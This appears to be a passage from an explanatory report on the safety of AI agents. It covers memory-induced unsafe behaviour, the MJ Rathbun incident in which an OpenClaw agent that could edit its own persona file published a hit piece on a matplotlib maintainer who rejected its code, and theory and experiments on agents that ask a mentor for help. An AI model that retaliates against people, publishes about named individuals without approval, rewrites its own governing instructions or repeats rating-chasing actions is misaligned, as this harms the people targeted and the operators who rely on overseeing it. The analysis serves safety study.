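Shao and colleagues suspected that the agents relied on past cases without considering whether those cases applied. They added an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently based on the current situation.

| What was measured | No memory | Memory | Memory with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
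| Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe answers in the 40 written cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The two-sentence instruction recovered between 28% and 38% of the lost safety, depending on the measure. That is a good result for such a short instruction, but an agent that still gives unsafe answers in half of these cases isn't fit to treat patients or handle refunds.

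A similar instruction worked much better against a different danger, malicious code. The researchers hid the code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious model, refused only 7.28% of the time without the instruction, but 69% of the time when told to check whether a project was safe.

The difference may be that an agent can find malicious code by looking for it. The shop's memory contains nothing false, since the customer did get a refund and give five stars. To see the problem, the agent would have to notice what the record leaves out, such as the cost of the refund or the reason for it. An operator could help by having the agent save the shop's costs and the customer's actual problem in each entry. The agent would then at least have the information it needs to see that a refund was unnecessary. Shao and colleagues did not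 test this.

### An agent publishes an attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own agents with a language model of their choice. It could edit its own instructions, which were in a file called SOUL.md. The evidence that it rewrote its own character is weaker than the evidence for the attack, although the case has become a standard example of an agent going wrong after such a rewrite.

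Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent proposed a small performance improvement by submitting a pull request, a proposed code change, on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that the pull request responded to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers, and that Shambaugh closed the pull request.

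Shambaugh gives his reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also spent more time describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding.

The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes its complaint that he had closed the request, but not "because it was wrong". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to 11 February and records that the agent had researched Shambaugh before posting. The agent later published an apology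 but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog and hadn't seen his account.

Some of the press coverage is unreliable. The technology site Ars Technica retracted its story because an AI tool had made up quotations that the story attributed to Shambaugh. The best sources are therefore Shambaugh's four posts and the statement by the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

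### The contents of the persona file

OpenClaw's SOUL.md combines features of a system prompt and memory, which Section 1 treated separately. It describes the character the agent should have, but the agent can edit it, and the edits persist into later sessions. The stock version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." Operators can normally rely on a system prompt staying as they wrote it, but an OpenClaw operator has to check whether the agent has changed SOUL.md.

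The operator published what they said was Rathbun's file, and Shambaugh reproduced it in his fourth post. The table compares some of its lines with the stock version. The stock lines come from Shambaugh's quotations and from a user's copy, *SOUL.md* (2026), saved about six weeks after the attack.

| Stock file | Rathbun's file | Evidence about who made the change |
|---|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "Your a scientific programming God!" | The misspelling suggests a person |
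| "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." | None either way |
| No equivalent | "Don't stand down." | The operator doesn't know when it appeared or changed |
| No equivalent | "Champion Free Speech." | The same, but the line misspells "amendment", which suggests a person |
| A caution about external actions | No equivalent | None either way |

Rathbun's file contained no instruction to retaliate or to write about people who rejected the agent's code. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people often use to get past a model's safety training. Parts of it even discouraged hostility. It included the phrase "charm over cruelty", and under the heading "The Only Real Rule" was an instruction not to be an asshole. The same rule allowed everything else as "fair game", apart from leaking private information.

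Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh suggested that the agent might have started with a mild description of itself as a coding specialist, edited it over time, and then interpreted his rejection as an attack on its identity. The published file makes this explanation less necessary, because an agent instructed to push back when humans try to "bully or intimidate" it could respond badly to a rejection without developing a new sense of identity.

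Who wrote the instruction about not standing down matters more than who wrote any other line. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes, which suggested that they had written it in a word processor, while the agent's posts used straight ones. In the file as he published it, the line about not standing down has curly apostrophes and every other line has straight ones. By Shambaugh's test, this line probably came from the operator, or at least from outside the agent. This is weak evidence, because the agent could have copied the line from a web page, but the spelling mistakes support the same conclusion.

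The evidence that the agent edited its own file is mostly indirect. The stock file invites the agent to edit it, some of the lines read like a model's writing, and the operator says they steered the agent very little. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it might have picked up a more combative manner. Some of what it read there would have come from humans. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity.

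Other agents of this kind may change their files very little. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes its author's personal assistant, an OpenClaw agent that kept most of the stock text and added a short section about what it had learned. One personal assistant is weak evidence about a coding agent left to itself on the internet, but it shows that an agent allowed to rewrite its file doesn't always change much.

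Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent edited and added others. The operator could narrow this down by publishing dated earlier versions of the file. Shambaugh had asked to see them before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version.

### How little the operator supervised

According to the operator, the agent had instructions to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It scheduled its own reminders to check for replies and look for new projects. The operator usually sent messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

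The operator, who wanted to follow the agent's progress without getting messages, also told it to blog often about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub. A post about the rejected pull request fit these instructions, and the agent could publish it without anyone's approval. Only the hostility and the research into Shambaugh still need explaining.

The operator says that they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. One sentence of the operator's statement, as Shambaugh quotes it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding denials suggest that the operator left out a "not".

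Nobody has been able to verify this account independently. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

Shambaugh's evidence that no person was posing as the agent is much stronger than his evidence that no person was directing it. In his third post, he used GitHub records to show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours into that period. The continuous activity and the speed at which the account produced long posts make it very unlikely that a person was doing all the work by hand. But the operator could have sent a one-line order at any point in those 59 hours, and the public record would look the same.

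Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they seem. The agent published a copy of its persona file that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator had access to the agent's blog and could have supplied both copies. The agent also commented on GitHub that it had not received guidance about getting along with maintainers until after the incident, but in the same exchange it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment.

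Money is a possible motive for staging the attack. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token an hour or two after the story began to spread widely. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders probably created it, which would fit what happened around Truth Terminal. The agent's apology and the absence of further attacks also count against a deliberate stunt.

### Why the experiment cannot explain the incident

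Shao and colleagues' results do not establish what caused the Rathbun case, although both involve agents that change by rewriting text. Their experiments traced unsafe answers to certain memories by giving the same model the same queries with and without them. The unsafe answers appeared only when the memories were present. The Rathbun case involved one agent and one rejection, and nobody knows what the agent would have done with the stock file.

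The kind of learning is also different. The service agent repeated actions that had earned good ratings, but nothing suggests that Rathbun had ever been rewarded for attacking anyone or had saved a note recommending an attack. If self-editing played a part, it did so by changing Rathbun's description of itself, a mechanism that Shao and colleagues did not test.

Even the assumption of fixed weights is doubtful for Rathbun, because its operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each model's weights may have stayed the same, but the agent's behaviour could have changed whenever a new model took over its files, much as agents' behaviour did in the takeover tests in the trading simulation. The operator hasn't identified the model that wrote the attack, so nobody can tell whether that model was unusually willing to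 write such attacks.

Researchers could still test the persona file by running several models with the stock file and with Rathbun's, having a simulated maintainer reject their code a hundred times under each file, and counting the personal attacks. They could remove the line about not standing down, and then the one about being a god, to see which mattered. The results would show whether an operator should worry about finding these lines, but not who wrote them.

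Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the public exactly how autonomous the agent was, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whether a person orders it or an agent comes up with it. That is true for the victims, but the way to prevent a repeat depends on how the attack came about. If the operator wrote the combative lines, deleting them would have fixed the file. If the agent added them, the operator would have had to lock the file or review each edit. The stock file does instruct the agent to tell its user about changes, but this works only if the agent reports them and the user reads the reports. If the operator ordered the attack, no change to the file would have helped.

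Shao and colleagues' instruction to treat memories as references also works poorly for a persona file. A past refund is only an example, so an agent can reasonably decide that it doesn't apply. But a persona file is supposed to govern what the agent does, and an agent that treated it as optional would ignore its operator's legitimate instructions as well as its own bad edits.

Requiring approval for posts about named people would have helped in more of these cases, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the file. It would have failed only if the operator wanted the attack. The operator said that the agent was already reporting maintainers' comments to them, and that they told it to stop asking.

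## Theory of agents that ask a mentor

Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn and how quickly, have studied agents that ask a mentor what to do when they are uncertain. The argument for a mentor is that some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending bitcoin to the address that Truth Terminal made up, and an agent that learns only by trial and error has to make such a mistake to learn that it is one.

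Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an "ergodic" environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. In such an environment, the agent can recover from every mistake, so it can safely try everything. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined what happens without that assumption.

### Why trying everything ends badly

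An agent is asymptotically optimal if, roughly, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, in any environment that a computer could simulate. This is a modest standard, since an agent stuck in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible inside the pit. Yet the paper proves that, with probability 1, such an agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, much as a psychiatric hospital may take away a patient's pens. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever.

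The reason is that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a certain roof twice and never does so again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has experienced but gives maximal reward forever after a third jump. The agent would stay well below the optimum in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. It must therefore jump a third time, and by the same argument a fourth, and so on. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1%.

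One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An agent that weighs expected gains against losses can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward is about 99%, and the expected loss from another test exceeds the expected gain. The agent then sensibly stops exploring, but it may permanently miss something valuable. With a mentor, the agent can keep learning without taking blind risks.

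### Asking while there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to many possible descriptions of the world and updates them as it observes more. It estimates how much the mentor's actions and their results would change those probabilities, and it is more likely to hand over control when the expected change is larger.

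A simple case shows why it defers less over time. Suppose the food bank's agent gives probability $p$ to the claim that a photograph needs written consent, and one answer would settle the matter. The expected information gain, in bits, is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This falls from 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.08 bits at $p = 0.99$, so the agent has much less reason to ask at the higher value. Under suitable starting beliefs, an agent has only a finite amount to learn in total, and its probability of deferring goes to zero as it learns.

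In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor would. It can earn more because it learns how the world works from the mentor's actions and then makes its own plans. In a small simulated environment with irreversible outcomes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor therefore doesn't have to be an expert at the task, but the designers must be able to trust it to avoid the harm they fear. Cohen and colleagues recommend a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

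*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a second, more cautious agent. It ranks its descriptions of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a level $\beta$. It then compares plans by their lowest expected reward across those descriptions and chooses the plan for which this is highest.

Suppose the food bank's agent sees three main possibilities for how a family would react to their photograph being published. It assigns 60% probability to delight, 30% to indifference and 8% to fury. Publishing the photograph would bring a reward of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1 respectively, and a post without it would bring 0.6 in every case. With $\beta = 0.85$ the agent considers only delight and indifference, so it publishes the photograph. With $\beta = 0.95$ it must also consider fury, so it leaves the photograph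 out.

Pessimism discourages new actions, so this agent needs the mentor to show it what else is possible. At each step it samples one description of the world and one guess about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs, and calculates the reward $X$ the mentor would then get. It compares $X$ with the reward $Y$ that its own plan guarantees in the worst case, and defers if

$$X > Y + Z,$$

where $Z$ is a random positive number. It also defers whenever $Y$ is zero. If $X$ is 0.9, $Y$ is 0.6 and $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15%. As it learns, its worst-case estimates approach the truth, the mentor seldom appears to offer more, and the probability of deferring again goes to zero.

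Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result. For any event in a class the designers choose, they can set $\beta$ high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent will not cause that event unless the mentor already has. The designers don't have to define the event, which helps because nobody can list every way an agent could embarrass an organization.

Both agents are idealisations. They must update beliefs over a vast set of possible worlds that must include the true one. Computing this exactly is infeasible in general, so the results show what a good approximation might achieve but don't provide a program that can be run.

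### Measuring the chance of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that doesn't use beliefs about possible worlds in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. At each step $t$, the agent faces a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor's fixed policy $\pi^m$ prescribes and takes that action.

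The central quantity is $\mu(x, y)$, the probability that action $y$ in situation $x$ avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. It may change from step to step. "Catastrophe" covers any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. Over $T$ steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,y_t).$$

The paper compares this with the mentor's chance. Regret is the expected difference between the logarithms of the two products:

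$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,y_t)\right].$$

For example, over a run of 1,000 steps, a mentor that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step avoids it for the whole run with probability $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.905. For an agent with a probability of 0.999 at each step, the figure is about 0.368. The logarithms of these two results are about $-0.10$ and $-1.00$, so the regret is about 0.90. Since $e^{-0.90}$ is about 0.41, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about 41% of the mentor's.

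This agent would meet the usual standard in learning theory, which adds up payoffs and requires only that the average shortfall per step go to zero as the run gets longer. Its average shortfall is 0.0009. But the average can go to zero even as the probability of disaster approaches 1. If the agent's extra risk per step is $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, it is only 1% in a run of 10,000 steps, but the chance of getting through the run is around $10^{-44}$. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to go to zero, so the extra risk per step has to shrink faster than $1/T$.

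The agent also gets less feedback than in the usual theory. It never observes $\mu$, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened but seldom learn how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

To use an answer more than once, the agent needs an assumption that the paper calls local generalisation. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. A doctor who can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. Formally, there is a constant $L$ such that for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

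$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If $L = 0.5$ and two situations are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's answer from one to the other adds at most 0.005 to the risk of catastrophe. An added risk of 0.005 may be acceptable once, but taking it 1,000 times would leave less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor. The agent's mistakes must therefore be both small and rare.

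### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation alone isn't enough. If the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor goes to zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case regret grows without limit. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one falls to zero in the worst case as the run gets longer.

The proof needs only two actions and situations described by one number between 0 and 1. Divide that range into $f$ equal sections and flip a coin in each to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and riskiest in the middle, where the chance of catastrophe reaches $L/2f$, the most that the construction can allow under local generalisation. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. An agent that asks far fewer than $f$ questions must therefore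 guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of $L/4f$, so the regret over $T$ steps is roughly

$$\frac{T}{2}\times\frac{L}{4f}=\frac{LT}{8f}.$$

The proof needs enough sections that the agent can't ask about each one, but few enough that each mistake still matters. For $Q$ questions, it uses about $\sqrt{QT}$ sections. If $L = 1$ and the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps, there are 100,000 sections, the regret is about 1.25, and the agent has about a 29% chance of getting through all the steps. If it asks 100 million questions in a trillion steps, its chance is about four in a million.

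This environment is hard because the mentor's correct answers follow no pattern from one section to the next. A real mentor's decisions usually have more structure, and the positive theorem depends on that structure.

### When a few questions are enough

Suppose the mentor withholds every post whose sensitivity score is above some cutoff. The agent doesn't know the cutoff, but a few answers will narrow it down. Theorists measure the complexity of a family of rules, such as the set of possible cutoffs, by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations that the rules can sort in every possible way. Cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can put a single post on either side, but no cutoff withholds the less sensitive of two posts and publishes the other.

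The positive theorem, from Plaut and colleagues, gives an algorithm whose total regret and share of steps spent asking the mentor both go to zero. It assumes local generalisation and a mentor whose chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls below some fixed positive number. The mentor's policy must also come from a known family that either has finite VC dimension, with no small group of situations coming up too often, or has finite Littlestone dimension. Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure for cases where an opponent chooses each situation after seeing what the agent has done. Cutoff rules don't meet this second condition, because an opponent can keep choosing scores in the middle of the range that is still uncertain. The same two conditions make ordinary online learning possible.

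The algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At each step it works as follows.

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that policy recommends.
3. If the mentor took that action in a saved case close enough to the present one, the agent takes it too. If there is no such case, it asks the mentor and saves the answer.

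Hedge keeps the number of disagreements with the mentor low, and the check against saved cases limits how much risk each one adds. For a run of a million steps in which one number describes each situation, the bounds allow about 100 disagreements that each add about 0.0001 to the risk, for a total regret of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Longer runs allow more disagreements, but the risk added by each one falls faster than their number grows.

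The guarantee weakens quickly as situations get more complicated. If a situation takes $n$ numbers to describe, the bound on the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps spent asking, $T$ = one million | Share of steps spent asking, $T$ = one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
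| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are upper limits, and a particular agent might need fewer questions. But the text in a language model's context takes far more than 100 numbers to describe, so the theorem puts no useful limit on how often the agent would interrupt the food bank's manager. The algorithm is also slow, because it keeps a weight for every policy in a list that can be enormous. For a family with VC dimension 10 and an accuracy of 1%, the paper's upper limit on the list's length is about $10^{36}$.

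### A safe mentor, recognisable similarity and time to ask

The low-regret result requires only a minimally competent mentor, but low regret doesn't make an agent safe if its mentor is dangerous. If a mentor has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, an agent that copies it perfectly has zero regret and a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 steps. Even a mentor with a 0.9999 chance avoids catastrophe for 10,000 steps only about 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, people should perhaps not use the application at all.

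The mentor's policy must also stay fixed. A manager who answers carefully in March but approves everything in June would violate this condition, and so would a mentor model that picked up the agent's drift from its records. The agent would then keep using old answers alongside new ones that contradict them.

Similarity is harder to guarantee. The algorithm needs a reliable way to tell how far the present case is from past ones, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or how to describe situations in numbers. Two photographs of families at the counter may look almost identical although only one family has signed a consent form. A measure that compares only the pictures would treat the photograph without consent as familiar, and the agent would publish it without asking. Plaut and colleagues prove that without the similarity assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy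 is simple and the situations are well spread out.

In practice, engineers would use software that detects unfamiliar inputs, but nobody knows whether it measures the kind of distance the theorem needs. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, calls it unrealistic to require perfectly computed distances. The game-playing agent described next provides one test of such software.

A language model's confidence in its answer might also indicate when it should ask a mentor. Plaut and his co-authors tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was correct, especially in more capable models. But in models trained for chat, these probabilities didn't match how often the models were right. An operator could therefore send a mentor the 5% of decisions in which the model is least confident,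 but shouldn't assume that a probability of 99% means one error in a hundred. A choice among four answers is also much easier to score than a week of an agent's work.

The theory assumes that the mentor answers before anything else happens. Plaut acknowledges that people may respond too slowly and suggests that the agent do nothing, or follow a safe fallback, until help arrives. Waiting is fine for a social media post but not for a car in fast traffic, where stopping may be dangerous. Answers also cost money. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2026) studies a system that must label each item by either calling a costly expert or guessing without feedback.

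The agent must also be willing to ask. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty, but he intends asking for help to be part of training, including training after release, and not a way to catch agents that already have bad goals. Designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective so that it has a reason to ask. This is a reasonable answer for new agents, but it doesn't cover an agent that has already learned "ask for money" and has no doubts about it. A rule based on unfamiliar situations could still help. If a week with a full bank account and an empty volunteer rota looks unlike anything in the agent's saved cases, the rule sends the decision to the mentor however confident the agent is.

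### Matching a mentor's safety without its values

Regret compares only the risk of catastrophe. An agent that never posts anything might never cause a catastrophe, so its regret would be zero or even negative, even though the food bank gets no volunteers. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm imitates the mentor's choices closely, but low regret alone doesn't require that.

An agent can imitate its mentor closely without learning the mentor's reasons. One manager might refuse to publish photographs without consent because she cares about privacy, and another because she fears a lawsuit. They give the same answers, so the agent learns the same policy from both. If the law later stopped requiring consent, the second manager would start publishing. An agent that compares only photographs would treat new ones as familiar and keep refusing, whichever manager had taught it. The agent's behaviour also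 doesn't depend on $\mu$, since it never observes the risks. This helps the proof, because one set of answers protects against every pattern of risk that fits local generalisation, but it also means that the agent never learns which outcomes the mentor was trying to avoid.

Cohen and Hutter's agent still pursues its own reward. If that reward is donations, learning from the mentor ensures that the agent eventually raises at least as much as the mentor would, and pessimism makes it avoid unprecedented events along the way. Neither the mentor's example nor pessimism makes the agent care about volunteers. The safety theorem also covers only events that have never happened, so it no longer rules out exaggerated appeals by the agent once the mentor has published one.

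### Earning reward, and doing without a mentor

Avoiding catastrophe is easier when it is an agent's only goal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) adds reward to the problem. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state, and allows states from which the agent can never return.

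Plaut's research agenda illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent can only guess between them unless it has a mentor to ask. The extended result covers rewards in general. Under local generalisation and the usual learning conditions, there is an algorithm for which both the average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero. An average is a safer measure here than it was for the chance of catastrophe, because an agent that falls into the bad state near the start loses reward at every later step, which keeps the average shortfall high. The 2025 preprint of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* reports that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the sense of the earlier theorem also earns high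 reward in these processes.

Liaw and Plaut removed the mentor in work published in 2026. As Plaut summarises it, their agent has already learned a policy that works in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows that policy or abstains for a reward of zero. It can measure how far each situation is from its training but not how well its policy will work there. It therefore tries the policy in situations close to familiar ones and abstains in the rest, and it tries the policy farther out when the run is longer. The average shortfall from the best possible policy goes to zero if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and similar situations always give similar rewards. The first condition would often fail for the food bank's agent, because today's post affects tomorrow's replies.

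Abstaining is easy to try with language models. Bonagiri and colleagues, including Plaut, told 12 models that they could quit a task, and ran them on 144 simulated tasks involving tools. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. A prompt that specified when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. No comparison prompt urged caution without mentioning quitting, so part of the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.

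## A game-playing agent that could ask for help

The guarantees for agents with mentors assume that an agent can recognize unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent that had learned the wrong goal could do this well enough to ask for help in time.

The agent played CoinRun, the video game in the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. A character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding monsters, to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that learns to run right earns as much reward as one that learns to get the coin. In testing, the coin can be anywhere, and the agent jumps over it and carries on to the wall.

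### The mentor and the triggers

The agent learned through PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing if it hit a monster or ran out of time. The mentor was another agent, trained on levels where the coin had moved. The original agent then played 1,000 such levels under each rule for requesting help. When the rule called for help, the mentor chose the character's next move, and then the agent resumed control.

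The game did not penalize requests for help, so an agent could have asked at every step. Trinh and colleagues therefore compared the rules for when to ask at equal rates of requests.

Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. At each step, the agent's network gives every possible move a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The agent then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Under each of the first four rules, the agent could ask for help when a particular number was low: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the move it had picked, or the logit of that move. The fifth rule used entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over many moves.

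The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. For example, they could have it ask for help whenever its highest probability fell below a level it had stayed above on 80% of training steps. In testing, the agent asked on very close to 20% of steps with this kind of threshold, and other thresholds matched their training rates just as closely. This was an early sign of trouble, because an agent that was generally less certain on the new levels would have asked more often.

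Two further rules used an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD to flag unusual observations. Deep-SVDD learns to map ordinary training data close to a single point, then scores new data by their distance from it. One rule applied it to the raw image of the game, and the other to the agent's internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network, which summarise the image for choosing a move.

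All seven rules beat playing without help, and the uncertainty rules did so even when the agent asked very rarely. The five uncertainty rules performed about equally well. Detecting unusual features worked clearly better than using uncertainty, and detecting unusual images worked slightly better.

However, an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than the five uncertainty rules and about as well as the two detectors.

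### Asking at the far wall

Under the uncertainty rules, the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level. By the time it became uncertain, it had usually made the mistake.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking worked because it brought in the mentor earlier. Suppose the character takes 20 steps to approach and pass the coin, and the agent asks for help at random on 10% of steps. The agent then has an 88% chance of getting at least one move from the mentor during those steps, and gets two on average. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no help during those steps. A single move won't always change the outcome, but a well-timed jump can land the character on the coin.

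The feature-based detector also spread its requests through the level. The researchers found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin, so its success doesn't show that it recognised what had changed.

### What the agent's features left out

To find out how much better timing could improve the results of asking for help, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves. At each step, these policies chose only whether the agent or the mentor would move. An operator seldom has the deployment conditions in advance, so this isn't a practical remedy. Both policies did far better than every other rule and also outperformed the mentor playing alone, so the mentor's skill was not what had held the other rules back.

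The policies differed in the information they received.

| Information used to decide when to ask | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image of the game | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy learned to ask for help when the coin appeared if its input was the raw image. Given the agent's features instead, it asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent as when it was present. It had learned to ask near ledges, because many of the coins were on ledges and the mentor could choose the right jump. This strategy worked well without any information about where the coin was.

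Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features probably don't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn full reward by running right and avoiding hazards, so nothing pushed its network to keep track of the coin separately. This would explain why its uncertainty didn't rise when the coin moved.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The policy may have come to rely on ledges because that strategy was easy to learn and already worked well, even if the features contained some information about the coin. A more direct test, which the paper does not report, would be to train a simple classifier to read the coin's position from the features. If the classifier failed on the second-to-last layer, the researchers could try earlier layers to find where the information disappears.

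### The trouble with waiting to be asked

If an agent's internal features don't represent what has changed, no threshold on its uncertainty can make it ask for help at the right moment. Lowering the threshold only makes it ask more often about what it is already uncertain about. The food bank's agent could ask its manager about the wording of every third post and still never ask whether the food bank needs money.

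One possible way around this, suggested in Section 6, is to send unfamiliar situations to the mentor however confident the agent is. The detector that worked on raw images did this, but it did little better than the uncertainty rules. The researchers suggest the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out against changes in the background, ground colours and monsters. Similarly, the food bank's full bank account might appear as one number in many pages of replies. A detector would need to give that number more weight than a burst of unusual slang, and somebody would have to know in advance that the number mattered.

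Random asking avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything. In practice, it is a form of supervision. A manager could have a mentor review a random tenth of the agent's drafts, and the mentor would soon notice if the feed was full of appeals. But if a single post could do serious harm, the mentor would miss it nine times out of ten. One miss matters less in CoinRun, because the mentor gets many chances to redirect the character before the level ends.

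### Training on levels that reveal the difference

The developer could instead try to prevent the wrong goal from forming. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies this in simple maze games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so it can learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average reward of 0.99 out of 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore leave the wrong goal in place. The mouse's regret on a level $\theta$ is the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy:

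$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

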